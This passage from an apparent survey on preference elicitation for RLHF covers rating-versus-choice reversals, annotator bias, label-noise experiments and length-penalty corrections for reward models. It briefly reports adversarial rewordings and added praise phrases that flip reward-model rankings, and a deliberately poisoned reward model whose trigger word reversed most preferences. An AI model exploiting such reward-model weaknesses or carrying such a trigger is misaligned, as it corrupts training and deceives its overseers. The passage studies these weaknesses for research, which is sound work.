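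In decision analysis, *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* reports that people's direct assessments of the outcomes of air pollution policies, when repeated, were quite stable over two weeks. Judgments of AI answers look less stable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people's verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent for 33% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. That figure includes changes to or from a tie, and the order of the answers, rather than noise, may have caused some of the changes. Still, noise on that scale could account for a mismatch as large as the one Bansal and colleagues found between ratings and choices.

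### The direction test

Noise produces reversals both ways, whereas a bias mostly produces them one way. Suppose every pair contains a more accurate answer and a warmer one, and people's underlying preferences are evenly split between the two. With the same error rates as before, the reversals would look like this:

| Cause of the reversals | Picks the accurate answer, rates the warm one higher | Picks the warm answer, rates the accurate one higher |
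|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 11% | 11% |
| Noise, plus a mode effect that favors accuracy in choices | 20% | 10% |
| Noise, plus mode effects that go either way | 15% | 15% |

The gambling experiments easily passed this test, since almost all the reversals went the same way. Analysts have also found one-way differences between their own methods. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* compares two of them. In one, people name the sure payment that they consider as good as a given gamble. In the other, they name the chance of winning that would make a gamble as good as a given sure payment. People generally look more willing to take risks when they name a payment.

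Noise alone can split the 22% unevenly. If 80% of people truly preferred the accurate answer, for example, the split would be 12.5% and 9.5%. But noise can't produce a gap larger than the difference between the two error rates, which is 5 points here, so the 10-point gap in the table's middle row must have another cause.

The test can miss an effect that varies from pair to pair, as the last row shows. It also requires sorting the answers by a meaningful attribute. Bansal and colleagues' reversals were nearly balanced between "answer 1" and "answer 2", but those labels are arbitrary, and the same reversals might be lopsided when sorted by length. Developers should choose the attribute before looking at the data, because if they try enough attributes, the reversals will look lopsided on one of them by chance.

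### When two methods agree

Agreement between very different methods is evidence that they measure something real, since otherwise their separate distortions would have to produce the same answers. Fischer (1977) used this argument to support building utilities one attribute at a time. For jobs described by three attributes, utilities built this way were very similar to people's overall intuitive judgments.

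Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is accurate if they share a bias. Asking which answer is better and asking how much better it is will probably give consistent results, but both are prone to the prominence effect. Ratings and choices could also agree because people favor longer answers in both.

*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* shows that agreement between methods can be misleading. Two hundred people weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods, and the researchers compared the results with weights from managers at the US Department of Energy. Swing weights and stated importance ratios agreed with each other fairly well but matched the managers poorly. Pricing out, in which people put a money value on each improvement, matched the managers best, but a majority vote among the methods would have rejected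 it because it disagreed with the others. The managers' weights aren't the truth, though, and students or members of the public might reasonably have different priorities.

A stricter test compares the elicited values with a known answer. In *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, John and von Winterfeldt taught people a formula for valuing diamonds, then had an analyst try to recover it by asking them standard questions. This kind of test can reveal a bias that every method shares, though people may find an invented formula easier to report than a real preference.

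Agreement also means little if people can see their earlier answer. Baron and colleagues asked people how many times worse one condition was than another, and put a person trade-off directly after each of these questions. Nine of 20 people gave identical answers to both, although they had answered the trade-offs differently when they saw them alone. The researchers point out that consistent answers can still be invalid, whereas inconsistency implies invalidity.

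### When the annotator has left

If a client's two answers disagree, an analyst can ask the client to resolve the disagreement, but an AI developer usually discovers it after the annotator has gone and has to decide what to do with the conflicting answers.

Many developers never have to choose between comparisons and ratings as training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on comparisons as common practice and says ratings are often kept only as metadata.

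If we know the error rates, we can calculate how much to trust conflicting judgments. Suppose again that choices err 10% of the time and ratings 15%, the mode has no effect, and either answer was equally likely to be the favorite. The two judgments are then right 98% of the time when they agree, but when they conflict, the choice is right only 61% of the time.

That is a good reason to discard conflicts, because a reward model learns very little from a label with 61% accuracy. Wang and colleagues did something similar with conflicts between annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference, dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. But if the mode does have an effect, conflicts between modes will cluster in pairs where one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer. Discarding them leaves mostly pairs in which one answer is better in both respects, and a reward model can't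 learn from those how to trade accuracy against warmth.

Down-weighting keeps these pairs but gives them less influence, for example by training toward a 61% chance that the chosen answer is better. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to estimate the weights when several annotators have judged each pair, using either differences between ratings or direct preferences. The method alternates between inferring the true preferences and estimating each annotator's reliability. If many annotators share a bias, the method can treat it as the true preference and rate annotators who lack it as less reliable. With only one rating and one choice per pair, there is no majority to show which of them is wrong.

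Recording a tie is reasonable if the annotator was nearly indifferent, but wrong if she cares a lot about both accuracy and warmth and each question brought out a different concern. A tie also affects the reward model, because it trains the model to give the two answers equal scores.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, tested what happens when a developer edits conflicting labels, though the labels came from an AI judge rather than people. GPT-5-mini both scored and compared videos of robots, as well as answers to questions about such videos. In 20.15% of pairs, the winner of the comparison had the lower score. Experts relabeled the few comparisons that formed cycles. The researchers kept the rest and changed the scores as little as possible until none contradicted the comparisons. For example, if the comparisons ranked four videos from worst to best and their scores,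 in that order, were 1, 3, 2 and 5, the method would average the middle two to 2.5 and round both up to 3.

They then trained a small reward model in several ways:

| Conflicting scores | Overall performance (out of 100) | Consistency between the model's own scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 77.1 | 64.8% |
| Left out | 76.6 | 67.1% |
| Edited and used in an extra stage of training | 78.0 | 71.9% |

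Leaving out the conflicting scores made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate. Editing them gave the best results on both measures, but the extra training may explain some of that, and the differences in accuracy are small. The researchers also prove that editing moves scores closer to the truth, assuming the comparisons are in the right order. That assumption is doubtful for human choices, where editing would copy the prominence effect into the ratings.

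Asking for another choice costs more but can resolve a conflict between the two judgments. In the noise-only example, confidence in the originally chosen answer starts at 61%. If one further independent choice agrees, that rises to 93%; if it disagrees, confidence in the other answer becomes 85%. But if the response mode caused the conflict, another choice will probably repeat the first. It would be better to flag the conflict while the annotator is still at the screen, show her both judgments and ask which she stands by. This is the closest equivalent to Keeney and Raiffa's advice, but the form shouldn't suggest which judgment to change, and the developer should keep the original judgments so that it can still measure the mismatch rate.

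Developers can also train on both kinds of feedback without forcing them to agree. The best reward models in Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 experiments were trained on the ratings first and then on the comparisons. One version scored 93.7 on RewardBench, against 92.7 when trained on the comparisons alone. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators say which of two answers they prefer and also mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs. An annotator who prefers an answer that leaks hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since the other answer may have left out something essential. One of the study's two reward methods gives an AI judge all of these annotations for a prompt, along with the annotators' written reasons, so the judge can take such omissions into account.

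## Do reward models learn what people prefer or how they were asked?

Training teaches a reward model to predict labels, whatever caused them. If annotators pick bulleted lists, the model learns to score lists higher, whether annotators picked them because lists help them or because a list looks more substantial next to a block of prose. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of that data can't settle which is right.

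### One score with two parts

Suppose answers A and B have the same content, but A is a list and B is prose, and annotators pick A 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then scores A higher by 1. That gap has two parts:

score gap = what the list is worth to people + what the way of asking adds

| Explanation | Worth to people | Added by the asking | Score gap | Share picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
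| People like lists | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| The side-by-side display makes lists look thorough | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| People slightly prefer prose, but the display outweighs this | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 73% |

More labels would only make the estimate of the total more precise, but what users should get depends on how that total is split, because they usually read one answer on its own. In the last row, they would be better off with prose.

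Reinforcement learning can turn a modest error in the reward model into a large one in the chatbot. If lists score higher by c, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, then an ideally trained chatbot's odds of writing a list are e^(c/β) times the original odds. With c = 1 and β = 0.5, a chatbot that used to write lists half the time will write them 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, it will write them almost every time.

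*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this for annotators who each add a personal bonus to answers with some attribute. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the labels reveal how their bonuses differ, but not the bias they share. For example, the labels can reveal that Ana's bonus for lists is 0.6 higher than Ben's, but not whether the bonuses are 0.6 and 0 or 1.6 and 1.0, because adding 1 to both and subtracting 1 from the real value of lists leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

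The researchers also gave 60 simulated annotators a shared bias to test how training affects it. The annotators judged answers signed with names and, on average, favored women's names. The researchers then trained a chatbot on these judgments using direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the chatbot itself and needs no separate reward model. The chatbot's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from about 50% to 96%.

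Adding a different kind of label can resolve some ambiguities that comparisons leave. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that give each answer both an average score and a spread. Doubling all the averages and spreads changes no predicted choice, so comparisons alone can't determine either. Adding judgments of whether each answer, taken alone, meets two set standards determines both. But the proof assumes procedure invariance, meaning that comparing answers and judging them singly measure the same underlying score, so the method can't be used to test that assumption.

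### Three places a pattern can start

A reward model may score long answers too highly because annotators mistake length for thoroughness, regardless of how they are asked. It also matters which annotators judge which answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of experts, who tend to ask niche questions, receive answers full of medical jargon and like the jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may favor jargon for everyone.

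If the same people would care less about length when rating answers one at a time, the way they were asked may be the cause instead. Working conditions may also affect their judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in an annotator's state during a session distort labels and, in turn, the reward model, and proposes a way to audit for this.

The pattern may also come from the reward model itself, even if the labels don't contain it. A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured these leanings by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the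 same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers are unlike ordinary chatbot use, but the annotators can't explain these differences, because both versions learned from the same labels. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related tendency in longer text. Reward models rank answers from their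 own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they were trained on.

Models can also learn different patterns from the same labels. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for superficial patterns in a dataset where models decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never", for example, is more common in contradictions, but a model may not rely on it. The researchers therefore edited such cues out of the text without changing its meaning and checked whether the model's predictions changed. The model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa relied on six. *UNMASK* also found superficial patterns in reward-model test data but didn't check whether any reward model uses them.

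Ferrara and colleagues found something similar with real annotators. In MultiPref, people favored answers at least one and a half times as long as the alternative about 73% of the time, and favored answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) just as often. DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 tokens to 385 but barely changed how often it used Markdown. Knowing how strongly the labels favor a feature is therefore not enough to predict how much training will amplify it.

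### Adding fluff on purpose

In ordinary data, longer answers also tend to be more detailed, so a correlation between length and being preferred is hard to interpret. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) or vagueness.

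To make each pair, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer with more of the feature, such as padding. They then had the model rewrite the padded version without the padding, and compared the two rewrites. Comparing the padded version with the original answer would have been unfair, because rewriting also changes other things, such as polish. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

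Four reward models trained on the same public preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Across the five features, a strong reward model tended to favor the embellished version, while people slightly disliked it (having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the model's preference and −0.12 with people's).

The 39.4% may partly reflect how disagreement was measured. People could declare a tie, but the researchers counted a tie as not preferring the embellished version. A reward model that scored that version even slightly higher was therefore marked wrong when people saw no difference. A majority vote of three people is also noisy, so even a perfect model would sometimes disagree with it. These problems are less likely to explain why the correlations have opposite signs.

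Disagreement also varied widely between features. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on list structure. That low rate mostly reflects a shared general preference for structure. Models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often. Two judges who each picked it at random at that rate would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

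Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have exaggerated. For lists the figure was 65.5%, but it is harder to show that the models exaggerated this preference, because people in the counterfactual test also chose lists far more often than the training labels would suggest.

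People in this test compared answers side by side, much as annotators do when they produce training data. The gap between people and models therefore can't come from a switch between rating and choosing, and more likely comes from the model's own tendencies. But the shared format also makes agreement between people and models harder to interpret. Both may favor lists because lists look good next to prose, and a counterfactual pair shows which feature people respond to but not why they respond to it.

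### Swapping the labels

If bad labels visibly damaged reward models, developers could catch many elicitation problems by testing the models. To check whether they do, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and reversed a random share of them. Wu then trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

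| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Accuracy here means how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. Wu also measured the margin, the average gap between the two scores. For the smaller model, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and for the larger one, it halved at 32.6%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have noticed little in either case.

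A shrinking margin between scores isn't always harmful, because random errors narrow margins without, on average, changing the order of the scores. If 95% of people prefer A, for example, reversing a random 16.3% of labels cuts A's margin from 2.9 to 1.4, but best-of-n selection would still return A.

Accuracy stayed fairly steady, but some individual predictions changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

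Where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the model lost nearly all of its signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from close pairs. That explanation is incomplete, because a reversed label on an obvious pair also produces a large correction in training. The result is still worrying, because annotators are most likely to follow the display when they have no firm preference, which is probably most common on close pairs.

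Swapping half the labels removes all information about preferences from them, yet the scores of the model trained on them still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length. Wu contrasts this with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels, but that figure is an ordinary correlation. The ordinary correlation for the model trained on noise was 0.15, so the comparison exaggerates the increase. The 0.39 is still striking because coin-flip labels can't teach a model to favor length, so the pattern must come from the model or the training process.

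Wu then used the corrupted reward models for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 answers per prompt, and scored the selected answers with the clean reward model. With half the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking at random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as n grew. Rising scores during selection are no evidence that answers are improving, since the highest of 64 scores is almost always above the highest of four.

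Large errors have gone unnoticed in practice too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

These experiments are better evidence about noise than about elicitation artifacts, because Wu's random swaps favor no particular kind of answer. A shared bias may not lower test accuracy at all, because the test labels usually come from the same form and contain the same bias.

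### Rewording answers until the score flips

Annotators' judgments can change with the wording of a question, and a reward model's scores can change with the wording of an answer even when its content stays the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested how easily rewording changes these scores, starting from pairs of answers that each model had ranked correctly.

In one test, the researchers found the words that most affected the score and had GPT-4o replace them with close equivalents, repeating this up to 15 times until the other answer scored higher. In another, they left the text of both answers unchanged but added a warning to the better one ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and praise to the worse one ("This response is helpful and safe"). They tried up to five such combinations.

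| Reward model | Pairs scored correctly at first | Flipped by paraphrasing | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 (8B) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 (4B) | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver (7B) | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These figures are for Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and the flip rates are shares of the pairs that a model got right at first. (The researchers also tested a reward model that someone had deliberately poisoned, where one trigger word reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences.)

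The flip rates measure how often a deliberate search finds a rewording that changes the order, not how often an ordinary rewording does. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises a chatbot's score, so worst cases matter, but the rates would be easier to interpret next to a figure for random paraphrases. The added phrases are a less convincing test, because an answer that ends with a warning against itself is arguably a different answer, and some people would change their minds about it too.

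The paraphrasing study gives the better evidence that reward models respond to things their annotators didn't care about. If the annotators chose one answer for its advice, replacing words with synonyms shouldn't have reversed the reward model's ranking. But the annotators never judged the paraphrased pairs, so the study can't show that the model's sensitivity to wording came from how they were questioned.

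### Few studies change the question

Most of this evidence concerns surface features of answers or the model's own tendencies. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the answers, Wu changed the labels after people had given them, and Christian and colleagues changed the base model. None of these studies asked annotators the same thing in two ways and then tested how the difference affected a reward model.

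Two studies described earlier come closer. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on choices and got different results, but the training labels came from GPT-3.5, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned people in different ways and found that the learned rewards changed, but they used a driving game with known rules. The HelpSteer2 team and Whitfill and Slocum both trained models on two kinds of human judgment about text. They compared the models' overall performance, not which features each model had learned to favor.

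It is well established that reward models pick up patterns people don't endorse. The labeling procedure plausibly causes a large share of these patterns, but this has been tested much less.

### When length is worth having

Some people would object that length and structure aren't artifacts. A longer answer can cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and a list can make a recipe easier to follow. The list result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* supports this view, since people's preference for lists was about as strong as the models'. Ferrara and colleagues agree that a longer answer is sometimes better, and they note that deciding which attributes count as bias is a value judgment that can't be derived from the labels.

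This objection is a good reason not to treat every preference for long answers as a mistake or remove it automatically. (The next section covers length penalties and other corrections.) But the objection doesn't show that the preference is genuine, because people who agree in one kind of side-by-side test may all be responding to how the answers are displayed. Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish a genuine preference from an effect of the display.

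| Test | Expected if people value length | Expected if length is an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Train on choices, test on separate ratings | The advantage of long answers carries over | It shrinks or disappears |
| Compare padded answers with plain ones, and fuller answers with plain ones | People like the added information, and perhaps the padding too | Padding wins about as often as information |
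| Give people more time, or have them use the answer | The advantage stays or grows | It shrinks |

Testing reward models across response modes requires collecting new judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on good-or-bad labels for single answers and found that it could also predict choices between two answers. But the researchers had derived those labels from existing comparisons, so people never judged the answers in a different way. The result shows that the data format is flexible, but it doesn't show that people's preferences stay the same when the question changes.

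Suppose a developer collects both choices and ratings, puts them on a common scale, and finds that doubling an answer's length adds 0.5 to its score when people choose but only 0.2 when they rate. The difference of 0.3 then comes from the way people were asked. The remaining 0.2 could be a real preference or a bias that affects both methods.

Comparing padded answers with plain ones is a useful check on that remainder. If people prefer an answer that repeats itself, they are probably using length as a sign of quality, unless they enjoy the extra words. If they prefer longer answers only when the extra length adds something, they value completeness, and a reward model that scores padding highly has generalized incorrectly from good labels.

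Giving annotators more time can make them less likely to rely on shortcuts. An annotator who picks the longer answer after ten seconds may change her mind after checking its claims or trying its instructions. But the work on constructed preferences suggests that time can also change what she wants, so her new choice doesn't necessarily correct a mistake. The developer gets better evidence by having her use the answer and seeing whether the extra length helped her finish the task.

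Any such test has to change whatever drives the bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model of a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results. Suppose an option works half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. To him, it seems to work 70% of the time. An observer who sees only his choices cannot distinguish him from a user who judges results correctly and whose option works 70% of the time.

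The observer can do better by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives it up, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts results that contradict what he already believes, keeps choosing it. This works because the bias depends on his beliefs, which build up over time. The same test can fail to detect a bias that stays constant whatever he believes. Similarly, a developer can miss an annotator bias that stays the same in every condition the developer tries. If people favor the longer answer because they see both answers together, giving them another five minutes to compare the two may not reveal the bias, but showing them one answer at a time should.

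## Can bias be removed after the labels are collected?

New labels cost money, and the original annotators are usually no longer available, so developers often try to correct the labels they already have. They can estimate how reliable each annotator is, use finer labels, penalize features such as length, or add pairs that discourage shortcuts. Each correction depends on an assumption about how the bias got into the labels, and developers can rarely check that assumption from the labels alone.

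### A reliability score for each annotator

The Bradley-Terry model treats all annotators as equally reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to relax this. Let Δ be the score gap r_A − r_B, and let σ(x) stand for 1 / (1 + e^−x). In the first version, annotator k reports her judgment correctly with probability q_k and reverses it otherwise:

P(k picks A) = q_k × σ(Δ) + (1 − q_k) × σ(−Δ)

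The second version scales the gap:

P(k picks A) = σ(α_k × Δ)

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses this kind of scale to represent annotators' ability. At 0 they guess, and as it grows they approach perfect accuracy. The two versions can fit the same annotator on close pairs and still disagree about obvious ones:

| Score gap | Fully reliable (plain Bradley-Terry) | Reverses 10% of judgments (q = 0.9) | Scaled gap (α = 0.78) |
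|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 98% |

The first version suits someone who sometimes clicks without reading, and the second suits someone who only struggles with close calls.

Annotators' reliability can be estimated without an answer key. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does this for pairwise comparisons by fitting the scores and reliabilities that together make the observed choices most probable, so an annotator who often contradicts the others gets a low reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates a table for each annotator, with the probability of each label given each true preference, which can capture habits such as declaring too many ties. But the method assumes that every pair has one true preference, so it can mistake consistent minority preferences for unreliability.

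Bias that all annotators share is harder to remove because it adds to the gap in value between two options, while the reliability term α only multiplies that gap. Suppose A is really worth 0.2 less than B, but the side-by-side display adds 0.4 to A for everyone. All the annotators then choose as if the gap were +0.2, and no positive α turns that into −0.2. A negative α for everyone would, but it would also reverse all the pairs they got right. Reversing every score and every α leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* points out, so the choices alone can't rule out that everyone is answering backward. The developer has to assume that most annotators lean the right way.

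The estimated reliabilities can also be wrong. *REALM* (2026) describes a method for training language models on annotators' labels and tests it with annotators whose true reliability the researchers knew. The method ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 tests. When an annotator's true reliability was 0.9, it estimated between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with several possible answers, but 0.28 on a dataset with only two options. Preference comparisons also usually have two options, so developers should trust the ranking of annotators more than the exact numbers.

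### Training on graded labels and ties

Reducing graded preferences to binary choices, as many developers do, can waste data as well as detail. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead turn each label into a number z, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.8 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and use this loss:

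loss = −z × log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) × log σ(−Δ)

With z = 1 this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With z = 0.8 the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.4, and with z = 0.5 at a gap of zero.

Finer labels should help because they are less noisy. If 80% of people prefer A, a yes-or-no label is 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also label a tie as 0.5, 60% could answer 1 and 40% 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

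This argument holds only if the average label equals the share of people who prefer A, whichever scale the form uses. Liu and colleagues call this condition the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report in which the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was one pound off. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. But the condition is procedure invariance for the group as a whole, which failed in the gambling and road-safety experiments.

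Their experiment couldn't test the assumption, because the labels came from a large reward model and followed it by design. They trained two small reward models on labels of different fineness, with these accuracies on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama (1B) | Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

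On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by half a point at most. Adding ties also had mixed results. With the number of pairs fixed, RewardBench accuracy was highest with 75% ties for Llama and 25% for Gemma, and some shares of ties gave lower accuracy than no ties. Training only on ties failed, since the model can fit every tie by giving all answers the same score.

Real annotators' ratings of preference strength have helped less. *ResponseRank* used the strengths people stated in MultiPref and gained 0.6 points on RewardBench, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Inferring strength from how much annotators agreed gained 3.0 points, though agreement can also come from a shared bias.

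### Taking length out of the score

If a reward model overvalues length, the simplest correction is a penalty:

corrected score = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer loses 2 points. A projection instead estimates the penalty from data. The developer measures how much the score rises with length on a fixed set of answers, controlling for other measured features, and subtracts that amount.

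Both corrections treat length as worthless in itself. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that doubling an answer's length adds 0.5 to its score when people choose but 0.2 when they rate. A projection fitted to the choices removes all 0.5, including any part that reflects useful detail. The developer can't tell from the choices alone that the correction should stop at 0.3, the difference between the two effects.

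In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what else changes when developers penalize long responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot by reinforcement learning against a strong public reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one (λ = 4) or a large one (λ = 8). They ran each version four times, then tested the chatbots on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open-ended trivia (TriviaQA), asking the chatbots to state their confidence in their trivia answers.

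| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The large penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot got more trivia questions wrong and expressed slightly more confidence. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of this, so the penalty must be responsible. The chatbot's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user pushed back didn't change significantly.

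Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that reward models score confident answers higher, and that a chatbot that must be brief drops hedges because they take up space. This is plausible, but they didn't measure whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from the fall in accuracy. The size of that fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. They also tested only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

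In a second experiment, the researchers applied published corrections to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. One correction, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve relating score to length across many prompts and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, this cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the *same* prompt, and among those answers the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three models switched from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher. The selected answers improved for two models, got worse for two and stayed about the same for one.

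Fein and colleagues (2026) developed a method that removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activations. It improved the selected answers for four of the five models. Three of the method's developers also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*, though they do report that the method failed on the fifth model.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Developers usually check a bias correction by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably show whether the correction removed the bias or only moved it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

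The proof uses four situations with the same reward model, correction and test set, but a different starting chatbot. The reward model adds up three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, so every test score is identical in all four situations. But in the chatbots' own answers, length is correlated with the other features in different ways.

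For the optimally trained chatbot, removing length from the reward changes each other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by the drift penalty β. With β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but confidence shifts too |
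| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Ending the reward for length improves quality if a chatbot's long answers tend to be its worst, but lowers quality if they tend to be its best. The test set can't show which is true because its answers didn't come from that chatbot.

The paper defines substitution broadly, as any change in another unwanted feature when quality fails to improve. In the third row, for example, confidence falls. The proof doesn't depend on a definition this broad, since confidence would rise instead if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5.

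The result also has limits. If the starting chatbot wrote the test answers, the developer can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, although the estimate is poor when training leads to answers the chatbot rarely wrote before. A test can also be informative without proving that a correction works. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

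### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training methods:

- Five lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own re-tests.
- Twelve improved quality after training or selection but didn't report enough about other unwanted features.
- Thirteen didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on quality.

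One of the five balanced the training data by length. On one dataset this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

None of the 30 provided enough evidence to certify success, and none measured the trained chatbot's confidence. Even so, the twelve corrections that improved quality may well have worked, and a small shift in some other feature may be worth accepting for that improvement.

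For future corrections, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- train a chatbot, or select answers, with both the original and the corrected reward model;
- report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality;
- repeat the test with at least two starting chatbots of different origins;
- report how spread out the scores are before and after, since halving every score preserves the ranking but has the same effect as doubling β;
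- try removing only part of the bias if quality doesn't improve. If a partial correction helps, the full one was too strong. If none helps, the correction probably removed something useful.

The hardest part of this evaluation is measuring quality, because advice to a grieving user, unlike an answer to a trivia question, can't be checked against a right answer. If annotators compare the corrected chatbot with the old one using the same side-by-side form that produced the original labels, they may prefer the old one because of the bias that the correction removed.

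### Finding more than one shortcut

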